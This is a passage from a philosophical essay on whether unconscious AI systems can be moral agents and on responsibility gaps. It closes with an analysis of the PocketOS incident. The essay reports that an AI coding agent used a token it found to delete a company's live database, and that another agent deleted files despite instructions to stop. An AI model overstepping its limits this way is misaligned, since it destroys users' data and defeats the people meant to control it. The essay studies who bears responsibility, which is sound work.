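The second capacity is having moral concepts, which for Semler means being able to use them accurately and flexibly, for instance by telling a moral rule from a mere convention. Some concepts clearly don't depend on experience. Someone can know that sandpaper is rough without having touched any. Pain is a harder case, because what it feels like seems to be part of the concept. Semler replies that there is also a third-person concept of pain, which we use when someone else is hurt. A being with only this concept would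 know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects behavior. This is enough for it to know what it ought to do.

The same reasoning rebuts Rodogno's argument. The blind woman lacks part of the concept of red, but nobody has the whole of any concept. She can learn that blue calms people, and might even infer that red suggests anger because it is the colour of fire and blood. A blind lawyer can argue competently about whether a traffic light was red. Rodogno could still say that the lawyer does not fully understand what red is, but that would be a claim about understanding rather than about having the concept.

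The third capacity, responsiveness to moral reasons, has three parts, which Semler illustrates with Aleks, whose quickest way home would injure a bystander. Aleks has to notice the bystander, count the injury as a reason against the quick route, and be able to change his route because of it. Véliz would add that he must feel the pull of the reason. Semler accepts that people often feel this pull, but denies that responding to moral reasons requires it. If we learned that feelings had played no part in someone's long series of flexible moral decisions, we would not conclude that this person had ignored moral reasons. Feelings can also interfere with responding to moral reasons, as fear and frustration do in soldiers.

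The fourth capacity is moral understanding, and here Semler borrows a list of six abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills. Take the judgment that Tom wronged Ana by breaking a promise, because she was relying on it. Someone who understands why this was wrong can:

1. follow another person's explanation of why it was wrong;
2. explain it in their own words;
3. conclude that it was wrong from the fact that Ana was relying on the promise;
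4. draw the right conclusion about a similar case from similar facts;
5. give the right explanation when told only that it was wrong;
6. give the right explanation in a similar case.

These are abilities to reason and to apply concepts to new situations, and nothing in them mentions experience.

### Empathy and first-hand experience

Many people will think Hills's list leaves out empathy. Psychologists and philosophers distinguish cognitive empathy, which is knowing what another person feels, from affective empathy, which is feeling it too. Psychopaths tend to have cognitive empathy without affective empathy. Véliz cites them as evidence that intelligence without moral emotions does not make a moral agent, and mentions a study in which participants who tolerated more pain also tended to be more callous. Semler suggests that psychopaths may instead be moral agents who behave badly, or that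 their other difficulties in governing their own conduct may disqualify them. In any case, the evidence is indirect because psychopaths are conscious.

Semler also argues that first-hand experience contributes less to moral understanding than we tend to think. If Mel claimed to understand depression because she has been sad, a friend with depression could fairly object. A man can understand why the treatment of women at his workplace matters morally without being a woman, and denying this would excuse him too easily. Many people understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, even though nobody knows what suffering is like for an octopus.

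However, all of these people have some acquaintance with pleasure and pain, and Véliz requires only that, not the same experience. Semler concedes this and says it is partly speculative to claim that a being could have moral understanding without consciousness, because we know of no such being. But Semler also argues that those who think consciousness is necessary must explain why knowing that pain is bad is not enough, and why having felt some pain would help anyone understand the rest of morality.

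One possible explanation is that an unfeeling being could only take other people's word that pain is bad, as someone who cannot taste has to take a critic's word that a wine is good. The comparison fails if the being has all the abilities Hills describes. Someone who cannot taste could not pick out a good new wine before the critics had tried it, but this being could work out that a new practice was wrong, and say why, before anyone had told it. If it could do this reliably, it would be hard to say what moral understanding it lacked, other than the experience itself.

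### What valuing is

Semler's argument does not refute Véliz's third premise, that an entity without feeling cannot value anything. Whether the premise is true depends on what valuing is. On one account, valuing something means pursuing and protecting it, treating threats to it as reasons to act, and giving up other things for its sake. An unconscious system could do all of this, so the premise would be false on this account. On another account, valuing something means caring about it in a way that one feels, which makes the premise true by definition.

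In support of the second account, Véliz quotes an earlier remark by Shoemaker that without emotional investment "all options are on an equal footing". But an unfeeling system can still choose between options, as a chess program does when it ranks moves. Véliz can reply that the program does not care which move it plays. The question is then whether ranking, pursuing and protecting could ever amount to caring without feeling, and Shoemaker's remark does not help to answer it.

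Semler also argues that if only feelings could motivate people, they would do good only to feel good or to avoid feeling bad. Most philosophers reject this view, because people sometimes act for the sake of others or because it is right. An unconscious agent could likewise want others to be well off, and it might have more such desires than selfish ones, since it would not enjoy satisfying the selfish ones. The first half of this reply does not answer Véliz, who holds that feeling makes another person's pain matter to us in the first place, not that we help people for the sake of a pleasant feeling. The second half relies on the theory that defines desire by what it does, which is the point in dispute.

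Human cases do not settle the matter. A man who is numb with grief may keep visiting his mother every day, and we would say that he values her although he feels nothing. This favours the first account, but he has felt love for her before and could again, so the premise remains unproven. A being that never felt anything but met every other standard for valuing would be a strong reason to reject the premise, but no human could meet that description.

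Véliz also doubts that an unfeeling machine could ever behave like a moral agent. A programmer might tell it not to make people cry, then have to add an exception for vaccinating children, and there would always be another exception. This argument applies less to systems that learn from examples than to programs that follow lists of rules, and it does not show that feeling would solve the problem.

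### What blame presupposes

The other main argument starts from blame. Bernáth (2021), in *Can Autonomous Agents Without Phenomenal Consciousness Be Morally Responsible?*, develops it from a paper by Robert Sparrow on autonomous weapons:

1. An agent is morally responsible only if others could, in principle, appropriately blame it.
2. Blame aims to make the wrongdoer feel something painful, such as guilt or shame.
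3. An unconscious agent cannot feel anything.
4. Therefore, an unconscious agent cannot be morally responsible.

Bernáth supports the second premise with an example. Suppose you blame someone, and they answer that you are right to be angry, they should have acted differently, and they will do better, but they feel nothing. You would be baffled, and you might wonder whether there had been any point in blaming them instead of just explaining what was wrong. If the act had been evil, you would still be angry and want them to feel worse.

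The example shows that we often want remorse from people we blame, but it is weaker evidence that responsibility depends on remorse. If we are still angry with the unfeeling wrongdoer, we presumably still think they are responsible. Bernáth could answer that this person, unlike an unconscious machine, is able in principle to feel remorse. But the wrongdoer seems to be responsible because they knew what they were doing and why it was wrong, not because they might one day feel bad about it.

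Some accounts of blame do not require the wrongdoer to suffer. On Smith's account, for example, the blamer asks only for a justification, which an unconscious agent that acted on reasons could at least try to give. Semler's doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), discusses a proposal by Björnsson and Hess that corporations can have everything we want from guilt except the feeling. A company can believe that it was at fault, examine its own failures, compensate the victims and change the practice that caused the harm. *Robots and reactive attitudes* (Antill, 2024) argues that sophisticated but unconscious AI systems could be fitting objects of attitudes such as love. If so, we would need a reason to think that resentment is different.

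Semler accepts that a company like this is responsible, but thinks blaming it still leaves us dissatisfied. After an oil spill, the company can pay and improve its safety procedures, but we also want someone to feel terrible. Semler therefore distinguishes between being responsible and being a suitable target for every kind of blame or sanction. Bernáth's definition makes responsibility depend on blame, which rules out this distinction.

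Shoemaker distinguishes attributability, answerability and accountability as three senses of responsibility. If an unconscious agent had Semler's four capacities, a bad decision could be attributable to it, and it could be answerable for that decision. It could also be accountable to the extent that accountability means accepting criticism, repairing harm and changing its conduct. However, it could not feel remorse. If blame requires the possibility of remorse, such an agent is not accountable, but it could still be responsible in the other two senses.

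### The Extension Argument

Bernáth thinks that the arguments from moral reasons and from blame are strong enough to stand unless something outweighs them, and that the usual argument on the other side does not. Bernáth calls this the Extension Argument and finds its full form in the work of Jaap Hage and Daniel Dennett:

1. No difference that matters for moral responsibility exists between advanced unconscious systems and adult humans.
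2. If no such difference exists, we should decide whether to hold either of them responsible by looking at the consequences of doing so.
3. It could turn out that holding unconscious systems responsible has good consequences overall.
4. If holding a kind of being responsible has good consequences overall, beings of that kind are responsible.
5. Therefore, it could turn out that unconscious systems are morally responsible.

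Hage supports the first premise by arguing that physical events have only physical causes, so conscious experience as such makes no difference to what anyone does. Bernáth replies that the same reasoning would show that experience does not exist, since physics does not require experience to exist or to have effects. If we answer that we know from our own case that experience exists, we also seem to know in the same way that it has effects, as when someone hits a finger with a hammer and the pain seems to make them pull their hand away. Denying that experience exists would not help either, because most people who judge actions by their consequences count pleasure and suffering among them.

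Bernáth also finds a tension between the premises. Accepting the first means giving up, on scientific grounds, the widely shared moral intuition that consciousness matters for responsibility, but the second and fourth depend on more controversial moral intuitions. As for the third, philosophers disagree about whether holding humans responsible does more good than harm, so Bernáth doubts that anyone could answer that question for machines.

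The objection to the third premise is the weakest of these, because something can be hard to find out without being impossible to find out. The objection to the fourth premise is stronger. As Bernáth points out, whether someone is responsible for an event depends on how things were when it happened or before, whereas the usefulness of blaming them depends on what happens afterwards. Blaming an innocent stranger for a theft might make a village more peaceful, but it wouldn't make the stranger responsible for the theft.

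This objection also applies to an argument on the other side. Véliz warns that if we treat algorithms as moral agents, the people who build and use them will escape blame. That may be a good reason not to blame algorithms, but it is not evidence that they lack responsibility.

Bernáth's objections do not affect Semler's argument, which appeared four years later, because Semler neither claims that consciousness has no effects nor infers responsibility from good consequences. For anyone who wants to defend the responsibility of unconscious systems, Bernáth recommends a different strategy based on the work of P. F. Strawson. On this approach, a community's practices determine who is responsible, so if people came to blame machines spontaneously, the machines would be responsible. However, Bernáth suspects that people who really blamed a machine would also have to think of it as conscious.

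### Awareness of one's own actions

In *First-person representations and responsible agency in AI*, Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller (2021) ask which of the usual conditions of responsibility AI systems would have most trouble meeting. They see no obstacle in principle to AI systems meeting the control condition, which does not require conscious deliberation even in humans. For example, someone who jumps into the water to save a drowning child without deliberating is still responding to a reason.

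The epistemic condition requires an agent to be aware of what it is doing, whether this is right or wrong, what the consequences will be, and what else it could do. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller argue that this awareness means having information available to guide action, which is closer to access consciousness than to phenomenal consciousness. An absent-minded driver, for example, has such information about the other cars. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller also cite a 2007 survey in which people rated God high on agency and low on experience, and frogs low on agency and high on experience. The survey shows that people can separate agency from experience, but not that they are right to do so.

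An AI system could represent consequences, alternatives, and rightness or wrongness without special difficulty. Being aware of an action as its own is the hard part. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller illustrate this with Marta, who takes a COVID-19 test that changes the colour of an infected person's nose. Bad lighting hides the change, so she goes to the cinema. A neighbour shouts that Marta is going to the cinema with COVID-19. If Marta does not realise that the neighbour means her, she knows what Marta is doing and that it is wrong, but not that she herself is doing it, so she is not to blame. Philosophers call the knowledge she lacks first-person or *de se* knowledge.

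Knowing more ordinary facts would not give a system first-person knowledge. Suppose that two robots, C3PO and R2D2, know every fact about their surroundings that one could write in a book, including that C3PO is talking and R2D2 is beeping. It seems that neither could work out from these facts alone which robot it is. Some philosophers explain first-person knowledge by appeal to conscious experience. If they are right, an unconscious system cannot have this knowledge and so cannot be responsible. Sebastián has proposed instead that first-person knowledge comes from the way living things maintain themselves, which a machine might also be able to do. Others deny that first-person representation is special. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller conclude that we cannot say whether AI systems could be responsible until we know which theory is correct.

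The Marta case gives some support to theories that don't require experience. When Marta realises that the neighbour means her, she can turn round and go home. Her realisation connects a fact about someone called Marta to the control of her own legs, which is a difference in how the information works. An AI system might have a similar connection if, on reading in a log that some program was deleting files, it could recognise the program as itself and stop. Using the word "I" would not be enough. The PocketOS agent confessed in the first person, but a model can produce such sentences because confessions usually take that form.

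### Decisions that might still belong to humans

In *Moral Agents Unlike Us (Extended Abstract)*, Semler (2025) rejects Indifference, the view that if developers one day build an unconscious moral agent, we should have no preference between it and a human for any moral decision, just as we have none between two equally good human doctors. Semler identifies two ways in which such agents would differ from us. The first is the moral status asymmetry: they could wrong us, but we could not wrong them, because they would not be moral patients. The second is the affective asymmetry: they would have no felt emotions, only states that play a similar role in thought and behaviour.

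The thesis chapter on the same subject applies the two asymmetries to particular jobs. In one example, a mechanic has to decide whether to move Mel up the queue because her cat is ill. Mel needs someone to consider her claim fairly and to be responsible for the decision, and an unconscious moral agent could do both. In another, a military commander has to decide whether to send Eleanor on a mission that may kill her. Semler thinks that soldiers and commanders need mutual trust and a sense of solidarity, and that a commander who decides wrongly should feel bad about it. An unconscious agent could not feel that solidarity or remorse.

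Semler argues that juries should also consist of humans because jurors are supposed to be the defendant's peers, and an artificial juror could never be in the defendant's place and face the same judgment. Semler notes that corporations can already be responsible but do not serve on juries. A jury as a whole may be a group agent without experiences, but its members are conscious. Doctors are an intermediate case. An unconscious doctor might be fine for a one-off screening, while a patient in long-term treatment might have reason to want a doctor who feels how serious the situation is.

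Semler assumes the moral status asymmetry without defending it. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) lists several views on which an unconscious AI system could be a moral patient because of its desires, agency or access consciousness. If one of these views is right, the moral status asymmetry might disappear. The affective asymmetry would remain, because it follows from the supposition that the agent is unconscious.

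Semler also assumes in the examples that the human and the machine are equally competent. If an unconscious commander would lose fewer soldiers, Eleanor might reasonably prefer it to a human who would feel terrible about her death. Semler claims only that we have a reason to prefer humans for some decisions, and does not say how strong that reason is or whether anyone has a right to a human decision.

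### Present systems

Even if unconscious moral agents are possible, existing AI systems may not qualify. Semler's thesis, completed in January 2025, argues that the systems of the time did not, because they lacked mental states, and so could not act intentionally, and because they did not respond to moral reasons or understand them. The claim about mental states is now harder to maintain, given the map and plans that Arghal and colleagues found inside a model.

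Some of the evidence about understanding is also out of date. Semler cites studies in which language models failed to multiply large numbers, failed questions that needed two steps of reasoning, or dropped correct answers when users made bad objections. Models have since become much better at long and difficult reasoning, so the first two kinds of failure are weak evidence about current models. A model that changes its moral judgment in response to bad arguments would still be a poor candidate for moral agency, but we would have to test current models to know how often they do this.

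Good results on moral tests would not be enough either. In one experiment that Semler describes, researchers gave GPT-4 moral dilemmas from a standard test of moral development and asked it to rank the considerations that mattered. The model scored at about the level of graduate students. Semler argues that the training data may have contained similar material, and that a model can name a moral reason without having used it to reach its answer.

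Semler argues that current language models do not have an ethics of their own, mainly because of how they are trained. Developers have people rank a model's answers and then train the model to produce the kind that people prefer. The model refuses to write something sexist because people would rate the refusal highly, and it would have written sexist answers if people had preferred those. Semler compares it to a man who holds back a sexist joke only because the women in the room would stop talking to him. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, also holds that current models lack their own ethics. To have one, on Lu's account, a system would have to work out its own moral principles, intend to act on them, and revise them when it found them inconsistent. Lu leaves open whether full moral responsibility would also require consciousness.

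The argument from training is not conclusive. Like the CoinRun program, a system can learn a different goal from the one its designers reward. So a model rewarded for answers that people like may not aim to be liked. It might have learned to avoid insulting people, or just to avoid certain words. Many children also behave well at first because adults praise them for it. Semler answers that children later learn to reflect on moral principles and that models trained in this way do not seem to. Researchers would have to recheck this claim about models' abilities as models change. They could, for instance, put a model in situations where the right answer and the popular answer differ, and see which it gives.

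The evidence from 2026 does not support calling current AI systems moral agents. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* notes that moral competence depends on many interacting considerations, and takes models' failures as evidence that they lack robust moral competence, even when their answers seem appropriate. Keshet denies that language models weigh reasons at all, including when their output contains moral reasoning.

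In one of Semler's examples, a philosophical zombie has harmed someone. It knows that it did wrong, can explain why, gives the reasons it acted on, and offers to compensate the victim. The PocketOS agent's confession partly resembled this, but nobody has shown that the agent treated the rules it listed as reasons when it sent the command. Without such evidence, we would have no good grounds for calling it morally responsible, even if we learned that it was conscious.

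## Who is responsible when an AI system causes harm that nobody intended?

If the PocketOS agent was not to blame for deleting the database, there may be no person to blame either. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that when a machine learns, there may be nobody who is responsible for what it does.

Matthias says that responsibility for ordinary machines depends on control. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle in the normal way is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects a candle to explode. Operators have control because they know what to expect, either from a manual or from a shared understanding of how candles work.

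Nobody can write such a manual for a machine that keeps learning. Matthias imagines lifts in an office tower that learn the building's traffic by trial and error. One of them leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory. The mistake was not a defect either, since a system that learns this way has to make some errors.

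With two premises added that Matthias leaves unstated (the fourth and fifth), the argument is:

1. It is just to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it and knew the relevant facts.
2. A learning machine's behaviour depends partly on what it picks up in use, so its makers and operators can neither predict nor control all of it.
3. It is therefore unjust to hold them responsible for some of the harm it causes.
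4. Somebody ought to be responsible for this harm.
5. There is nobody else to hold responsible.
6. Therefore, there is a responsibility gap.

### Where the argument needs an agent

Matthias thinks it does not matter whether machines are really intelligent, because the gap concerns the people who make and use them. That is true of the first three steps, since a lift that went to floors at random would be just as unpredictable, and its maker would have the same excuse.

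People don't claim that somebody ought to be responsible for every harm. In another of Matthias's examples, a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm. Visibility is poor, signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias says that nobody is responsible and that society bears the cost, as it does with other accidents.

Now suppose that the vehicle steers itself, using what it has learned about Martian terrain, and falls into a hole. The technician is no more at fault than before. If this loss leaves a gap and the earlier one did not, the reason seems to be that, as Matthias puts it, the control software itself took the decision. List makes this explicit by adopting Johannes Himmelreich's definition, under which a responsibility gap occurs when something that can act but cannot bear responsibility does something, nobody else is fully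 responsible for it, and a normal human who had done it would have been. By this definition, if the software does not act, the loss is an accident like the earlier one and leaves no gap.

If the losses differ because people chose to let the second vehicle drive itself, then those people took a risk. They are responsible if they took it carelessly. If the risk was reasonable, the loss is sad but nobody is to blame, as when a patient dies during a well-performed operation.

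The argument also assumes that unpredictability excuses manufacturers and operators, but List denies that it is enough by itself. Someone who drops stones from a motorway bridge cannot predict which car the stones will hit, but knows enough to be responsible for the injuries. Matthias replies that statistics don't guarantee against a particular error, and so don't settle who is responsible for it. That is true, but people can be to blame for exposing others to a kind of error without foreseeing the particular one. In a footnote, Matthias accepts something close to this, that a manufacturer might be responsible for having sold its lifts if it failed to warn buyers about them.

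The machines have also changed since 2004. A language model's internal numbers usually stay fixed while people use it, so it does not change after delivery as the lift does. It is unpredictable mainly because training produced those numbers and because people use it in so many different situations. Researchers can now use probes to recover some of the information stored in a neural network, which Matthias wrote that nobody could look at. Developers can therefore find out more about a model before release than Matthias's lift-maker could about the lift's later behaviour, and they have less excuse for not trying.

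### A weapon that chooses its targets

Sparrow's version in *Killer Robots* (2007) gives agency a larger role. Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. The aircraft does this deliberately, not through a targeting error. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or wants to frighten the other enemy soldiers who are watching. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge.

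Sparrow considers whether to blame the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and a system that learns can make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged. The commanding officer ordered the mission but did not choose the target. The machine chose it, but Sparrow argues that we could not punish a machine. Yet a just war requires that somebody can be responsible for each death, partly out of respect for the enemy and partly because grieving relatives are entitled to know who killed their family members and why. Sparrow therefore concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

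The officer is the most plausible candidate. An officer who fires long-range artillery accepts the risk that shells will land in the wrong place, and is responsible if they do. Sparrow grants that we could treat autonomous weapons the same way if they were merely harder to predict than artillery. On this view, the officer is excused because the weapon chooses its own targets, and nobody else can be responsible for what an agent does autonomously.

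That principle is too strong even for human adults. If a pub landlord hands a drunk customer his car keys and the customer crashes, the landlord shares the responsibility, although the customer chose to drive. Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who have enough autonomy to escape their commanders' control but not enough to be responsible themselves. The comparison seems to support the opposite conclusion. If a commander gives a child a rifle and sends him into a village, most of us would blame the commander for the deaths, and the child's immaturity makes the commander's decision worse.

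Sparrow's worry about unfairness is more convincing where the officer had no choice of weapon and had good reason to think it would operate within the laws of war, because blaming that officer would be unjust. But other people tested the weapon, bought it and assured the officer that it would operate lawfully, and Sparrow's argument succeeds only if all of them acted reasonably too.

### The wish to punish someone

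If a delivery robot breaks a pedestrian's leg and nobody was careless, the law can still make the owner pay, or an insurance fund can pay. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), Danaher calls the lack of anyone to pay a compensation gap. He argues that a retribution gap, the lack of anyone who deserves punishment, will be harder to close.

Danaher argues that when people suffer harm, they look for a wrongdoer who deserves to suffer for it. As robots do more, they will cause more harm, but they lack the mental capacities needed to deserve punishment. Often their makers will not have intended the harm or been reckless about it. Even when the makers deserve some blame, a large team will share it, and each member's part may seem tiny compared with a death. People will then want to punish someone but have no proper target.

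Someone who believes in retribution could reply that nothing has gone wrong, because nobody who deserves punishment has escaped it. Danaher accepts this. The gap he describes is between people's desire to punish someone and the lack of anyone who deserves it, and it matters because people may punish a scapegoat or lose trust in a legal system that punishes nobody. He adds that opponents of retribution might welcome the gap as a chance to argue for other ways of responding to harm.

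Danaher's argument requires only that people respond to the harm as if somebody had done it to them, whether or not robots are agents. In the sitcom *Fawlty Towers*, Basil Fawlty thrashes his broken-down car with a branch, and Danaher considers whether people might satisfy their wish for retribution in the same way with robots. They might, but they would be fooling themselves, and manufacturers would have a reason to build robots that attract blame.

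### Holding the system to account

If no person is responsible, one might hold the machine to account. Floridi and Sanders think an artificial agent can be accountable without being responsible. According to *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025), Floridi and Sanders suggest censuring such an agent by monitoring and modifying it, moving it to a disconnected part of cyberspace, or deleting it. Schmitz and Bryson object that security teams do the same to any harmful program, and that we don't hold a fly responsible by swatting it.

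List's proposal is more ambitious and starts from corporations. In 1987, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but no individual's legal responsibility seemed proportionate to the disaster. List argues that holding the company itself responsible might have avoided this gap in responsibility.

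Holding the company responsible would fill a gap, but that does not show that it was responsible. As List points out, a hurricane does not become responsible just because nobody else is. The company must meet the conditions of moral responsibility, and List thinks well-organised companies can, because they have procedures for deciding what is permissible and acting on the decision. People can put a moral objection to such a company and get a reasoned answer, which makes it what the philosopher Philip Pettit calls "conversable". List thinks an AI system could in principle be conversable too.

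List would therefore let autonomous systems make high-stakes decisions only if they, or people who legally represent them, are fit to be held responsible. Money or insurance would have to be available to pay for any harm. Systems might also carry an "ethical black box", a recorder like the one in an aircraft, so that investigators could reconstruct a decision. These requirements are meant to stop companies from handing risky decisions to a machine and then blaming the algorithm.

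The obvious objection is that blaming or punishing something is pointless if it feels nothing. Sparrow argues that docking a robot's wages, or restraining, damaging or destroying it, would not be punishment unless the robot suffered. Its suffering would also have to matter to us, so that if we found out we had punished an innocent robot, we would feel that we had wronged it and owed it something.

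This is a good objection to retribution, but we also sanction people for other reasons. A fine can pay the victim, a driving ban can keep a dangerous driver off the road, and the prospect of either can make people more careful. An unconscious system could pay from a fund or lose its access to a company's servers. It could also be built to change its behaviour in response to penalties. Cogley's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* defends punishing military robots, and the case for doing so is strongest when the punishment would change what they do.

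Schmitz and Bryson object to using penalties to deter AI systems, and their objection does not depend on whether the systems are conscious. People's fear of prison or of losing their job is lasting and hard to remove. A developer can make an AI system respond to penalties, but the developer, an operator or a hacker can also remove that response or delete the system's memory of past penalties. Schmitz and Bryson conclude that no digital system can be a moral agent. That conclusion goes too far, because a person would still know right from wrong even if a drug could switch off their fear of punishment. But their objection does show that we could not rely on such penalties without also controlling the people who can alter the system.

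The comparison with corporations is also weak on deterrence. A fine changes a company's behaviour because its owners lose money and its managers may lose their jobs. An AI system has no members who would care about such losses. If its owner pays the fine, the owner has a reason to use a safer system. This may be a good arrangement, but it works by holding a person or company to account. Danaher notes that even when real corporations are fined, people are often left unsatisfied. After the 2008 financial crisis, many wanted individual bankers to be punished as well as banks.

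It is also unclear what one would penalize in the PocketOS case. If the agent was the running system and not the model, whatever intention it had may have ended with the task. Anthropic could retrain the model, but other customers were using the same model for work that had gone well. Retraining might prevent another deletion, as a recall of faulty brakes prevents another crash, but it would be odd to say that retraining holds that agent to account.

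### Tracing responsibility to people

Many philosophers would look for the people responsible rather than blame the AI system. Sven Nyholm accepts that automated systems have a limited kind of agency, but argues that they usually exercise it together with humans. Humans set the goals, supervise the system, and can stop it or change how it works, so they are responsible for what it does on their behalf.

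Deborah Johnson reaches a similar conclusion, although she holds that a computer system is an artefact that carries the intentions of its designers and users and forms none of its own. The CoinRun program, which learned a goal that nobody had chosen for it, is evidence against this view. But Johnson also argues that whether a responsibility gap appears depends on human choices, such as who has to test a system and who has to answer when it fails. This argument does not require the machine to lack intentions.

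Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that technology creates no responsibility gap, because responsibility is a flexible practice that can extend to new kinds of technology. Kiener (2025) also rejects the gap and argues that there is an abundance of responsibility. On his view, many people are responsible for the harm an AI system causes, and the difficulty is how to deal with so many of them.

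All of these views face the objection that people officially in charge may have little real control. Sparrow expects air combat to become too fast for a human to approve each shot. Even pilots who make the final decision may depend on a computer to identify hostile aircraft. Matthias describes a machine that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. Nobody there can check its diagnoses, and the machine would be unnecessary if somebody could.

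One reply is that people can be responsible because of their earlier decisions. We blame drunk drivers who can no longer control the car, because they could have decided not to drive. Similarly, people who let a system act faster than they can supervise it are responsible for having done so. Danaher considers a rule that would make this explicit by holding senior managers responsible for their company's robots, as military commanders are for their troops. The managers would know this before releasing the robots.

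Such a rule would make companies more careful, but it could also lead to injustice. Danaher gives the example of Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general whom the Allies executed for crimes his troops had committed in the Philippines. Communications had broken down, and he allegedly did not know what the troops were doing. Announcing a rule in advance warns people that they will have to pay for harm, but it cannot make them guilty of harm they had no reasonable way to prevent.

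We can blame someone for an earlier decision only if that decision was wrong. Suppose the cancer-detection machine tells a healthy woman she has cancer. Its programmers made it more likely to raise false alarms than to miss a tumour, because a missed tumour is worse. Suppose also that the clinic warned her about false alarms and could not have tested anyone without the machine. All of these decisions were right, so nobody is to blame for her distress.

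Tigard could say, rightly, that we should still find a way to respond to her. The clinic can apologise, pay for another test and report the error to the programmers. But if blame requires control and knowledge, a more flexible practice of holding people responsible will not make anyone blameworthy. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, trace the problem to how we think about responsibility rather than to the technology. If facts about control and knowledge settle who is responsible, there can be cases in which nobody is, whereas a community could close the gap by changing its practice if the practice itself settles who is responsible.

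### Accepting a gap or volunteering to fill it

Perhaps some responsibility gaps do no harm. Peter Königs asks those who believe in such gaps to explain more clearly when one occurs and why it matters. If the worry is that people will be careless when nobody can blame them, lawmakers can give them other reasons to be careful. The woman with the false diagnosis needs another test and perhaps some money, and she can get both even if nobody is to blame.

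Danaher later argued in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that some responsibility gaps are welcome. Some moral choices are tragic, in that every option involves a serious wrong or loss. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients may be troubled by the decision for life, even after choosing as well as anyone could. Letting a machine choose might spare the doctor this burden.

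However, people who benefit from a responsibility gap have a reason to create one. A hospital that let a machine choose between patients would also avoid awkward questions about why it had only one ventilator. This danger motivates List's licensing proposal. It therefore makes sense to accept a gap only when the people who chose the machine can show that their choice was reasonable, so they still have to answer for that choice.

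Kiener has also proposed, in earlier work, that people can fill a gap voluntarily. If I say you can borrow my car, that makes it permissible for you to do so. Similarly, if I declare myself answerable for harm that an AI system has caused, that might make me answerable. I would then have a duty to explain what happened and respond to those who suffered, but Kiener does not think I would become liable to blame and punishment.

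This restriction avoids the problem of innocent people volunteering for guilt, but it conflicts with Smith's account of answerability, because a declaration cannot make the machine's choice reflect my own judgment. Kiener's proposal fits better with a looser sense of answerability, in which a new head of department answers for mistakes made before she arrived. Another problem, a practical one, is that the people who ought to answer may not volunteer.

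The PocketOS case shows why a company's response to harm can matter apart from money. While the data was still missing, Crane complained that Railway's chief executive should have called him personally. Leib reports that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of the two making contact, and Crane publicly praised the chief executive's quick response. Railway could help without first settling how much of the deletion was its fault.

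### When blame lands in the wrong place

A responsibility gap may go unnoticed because someone innocent is taking the blame. Madeleine Elish compares this to the crumple zone of a car, the part designed to collapse in a crash to protect the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human takes the blame for the failure of an automated system they had little power to control, and the system's reputation survives. Schmitz and Bryson warn that this can happen to officials who oversee AI systems they cannot steer or check.

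A common remedy for incidents like the PocketOS deletion is to have a person approve destructive commands. That person could become a crumple zone if they cannot tell what they are approving. The agent's command identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers beginning "3d2c42fb". Someone who had already approved fifty harmless commands that day might well have approved this one too, and then taken the blame. Making the person type the volume's name, as Crane suggests, would be better, but only if the name makes clear that the volume holds live data. Approval gives a person real control only if they know what the command will do and have time to refuse.

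People can also blame the machine. Schmitz and Bryson use the term "ethics sink" for a responsibility gap that people fail to see because they mistake something for a moral agent. Suppose a benefits office uses an AI system to reject claims, and an official tells a claimant that the system made a bad decision and that the office has since retrained it. The claimant may think the office has dealt with whoever was responsible, even though no one has explained who chose the system, who tested it, or why no official checked the decision.

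Schmitz and Bryson argue that ethics sinks result from design decisions, not from AI as such. They recommend that public bodies keep clear lines of human responsibility and use AI only where staff can verify that it is working. Staff can do this without understanding the model's arithmetic. For example, if a system lists the points on which two documents disagree, an official can check the list by reading the documents.

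An ethics sink requires a mistake about moral agency, which is to stop looking for responsible people after finding something that acted. Someone who says only that the PocketOS agent acted on a goal has not made that mistake. If a future system had the capacities Semler describes, calling it a moral agent would not be a mistake, although people could still use it as an excuse.

### Who was responsible for the PocketOS deletion?

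Two companies count as developers in the PocketOS case. One of them, Anthropic, built the model and controlled its training, but did not control the token or Railway's API. It could have known that coding agents sometimes take destructive steps, but not that this one would find this token. Whether Anthropic was at fault depends on how often the model took such steps in testing and how the company responded, which the accounts of the incident do not cover. Crane left the model maker's responsibility for a separate article.

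Cursor controlled the software through which the model ran commands, and its documentation described guardrails that could stop actions that might destroy a live system. Crane also reports that in December 2025 a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug after an agent had deleted files and ended running programs despite instructions to stop. If so, Cursor knew its agents could override instructions and its protections could fail. It had enough control and knowledge to be responsible for how those protections worked and for any false confidence its documentation gave customers.

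PocketOS deployed the agent, and the AI Incident Database lists both the company and Crane as deployers. PocketOS controlled where it kept the token, what the agent could read, and whether it had a recent copy of its data outside Railway. It did not know how much the token could do, but it could still have recognized that an agent might use any password it can find and that a business should keep an independent backup. PocketOS therefore bears some blame for the missing backup, unless one accepts the strict view that ignorance is culpable only if it comes from knowingly doing wrong. It bears less blame for the token, because Railway's design made the mistake easy.

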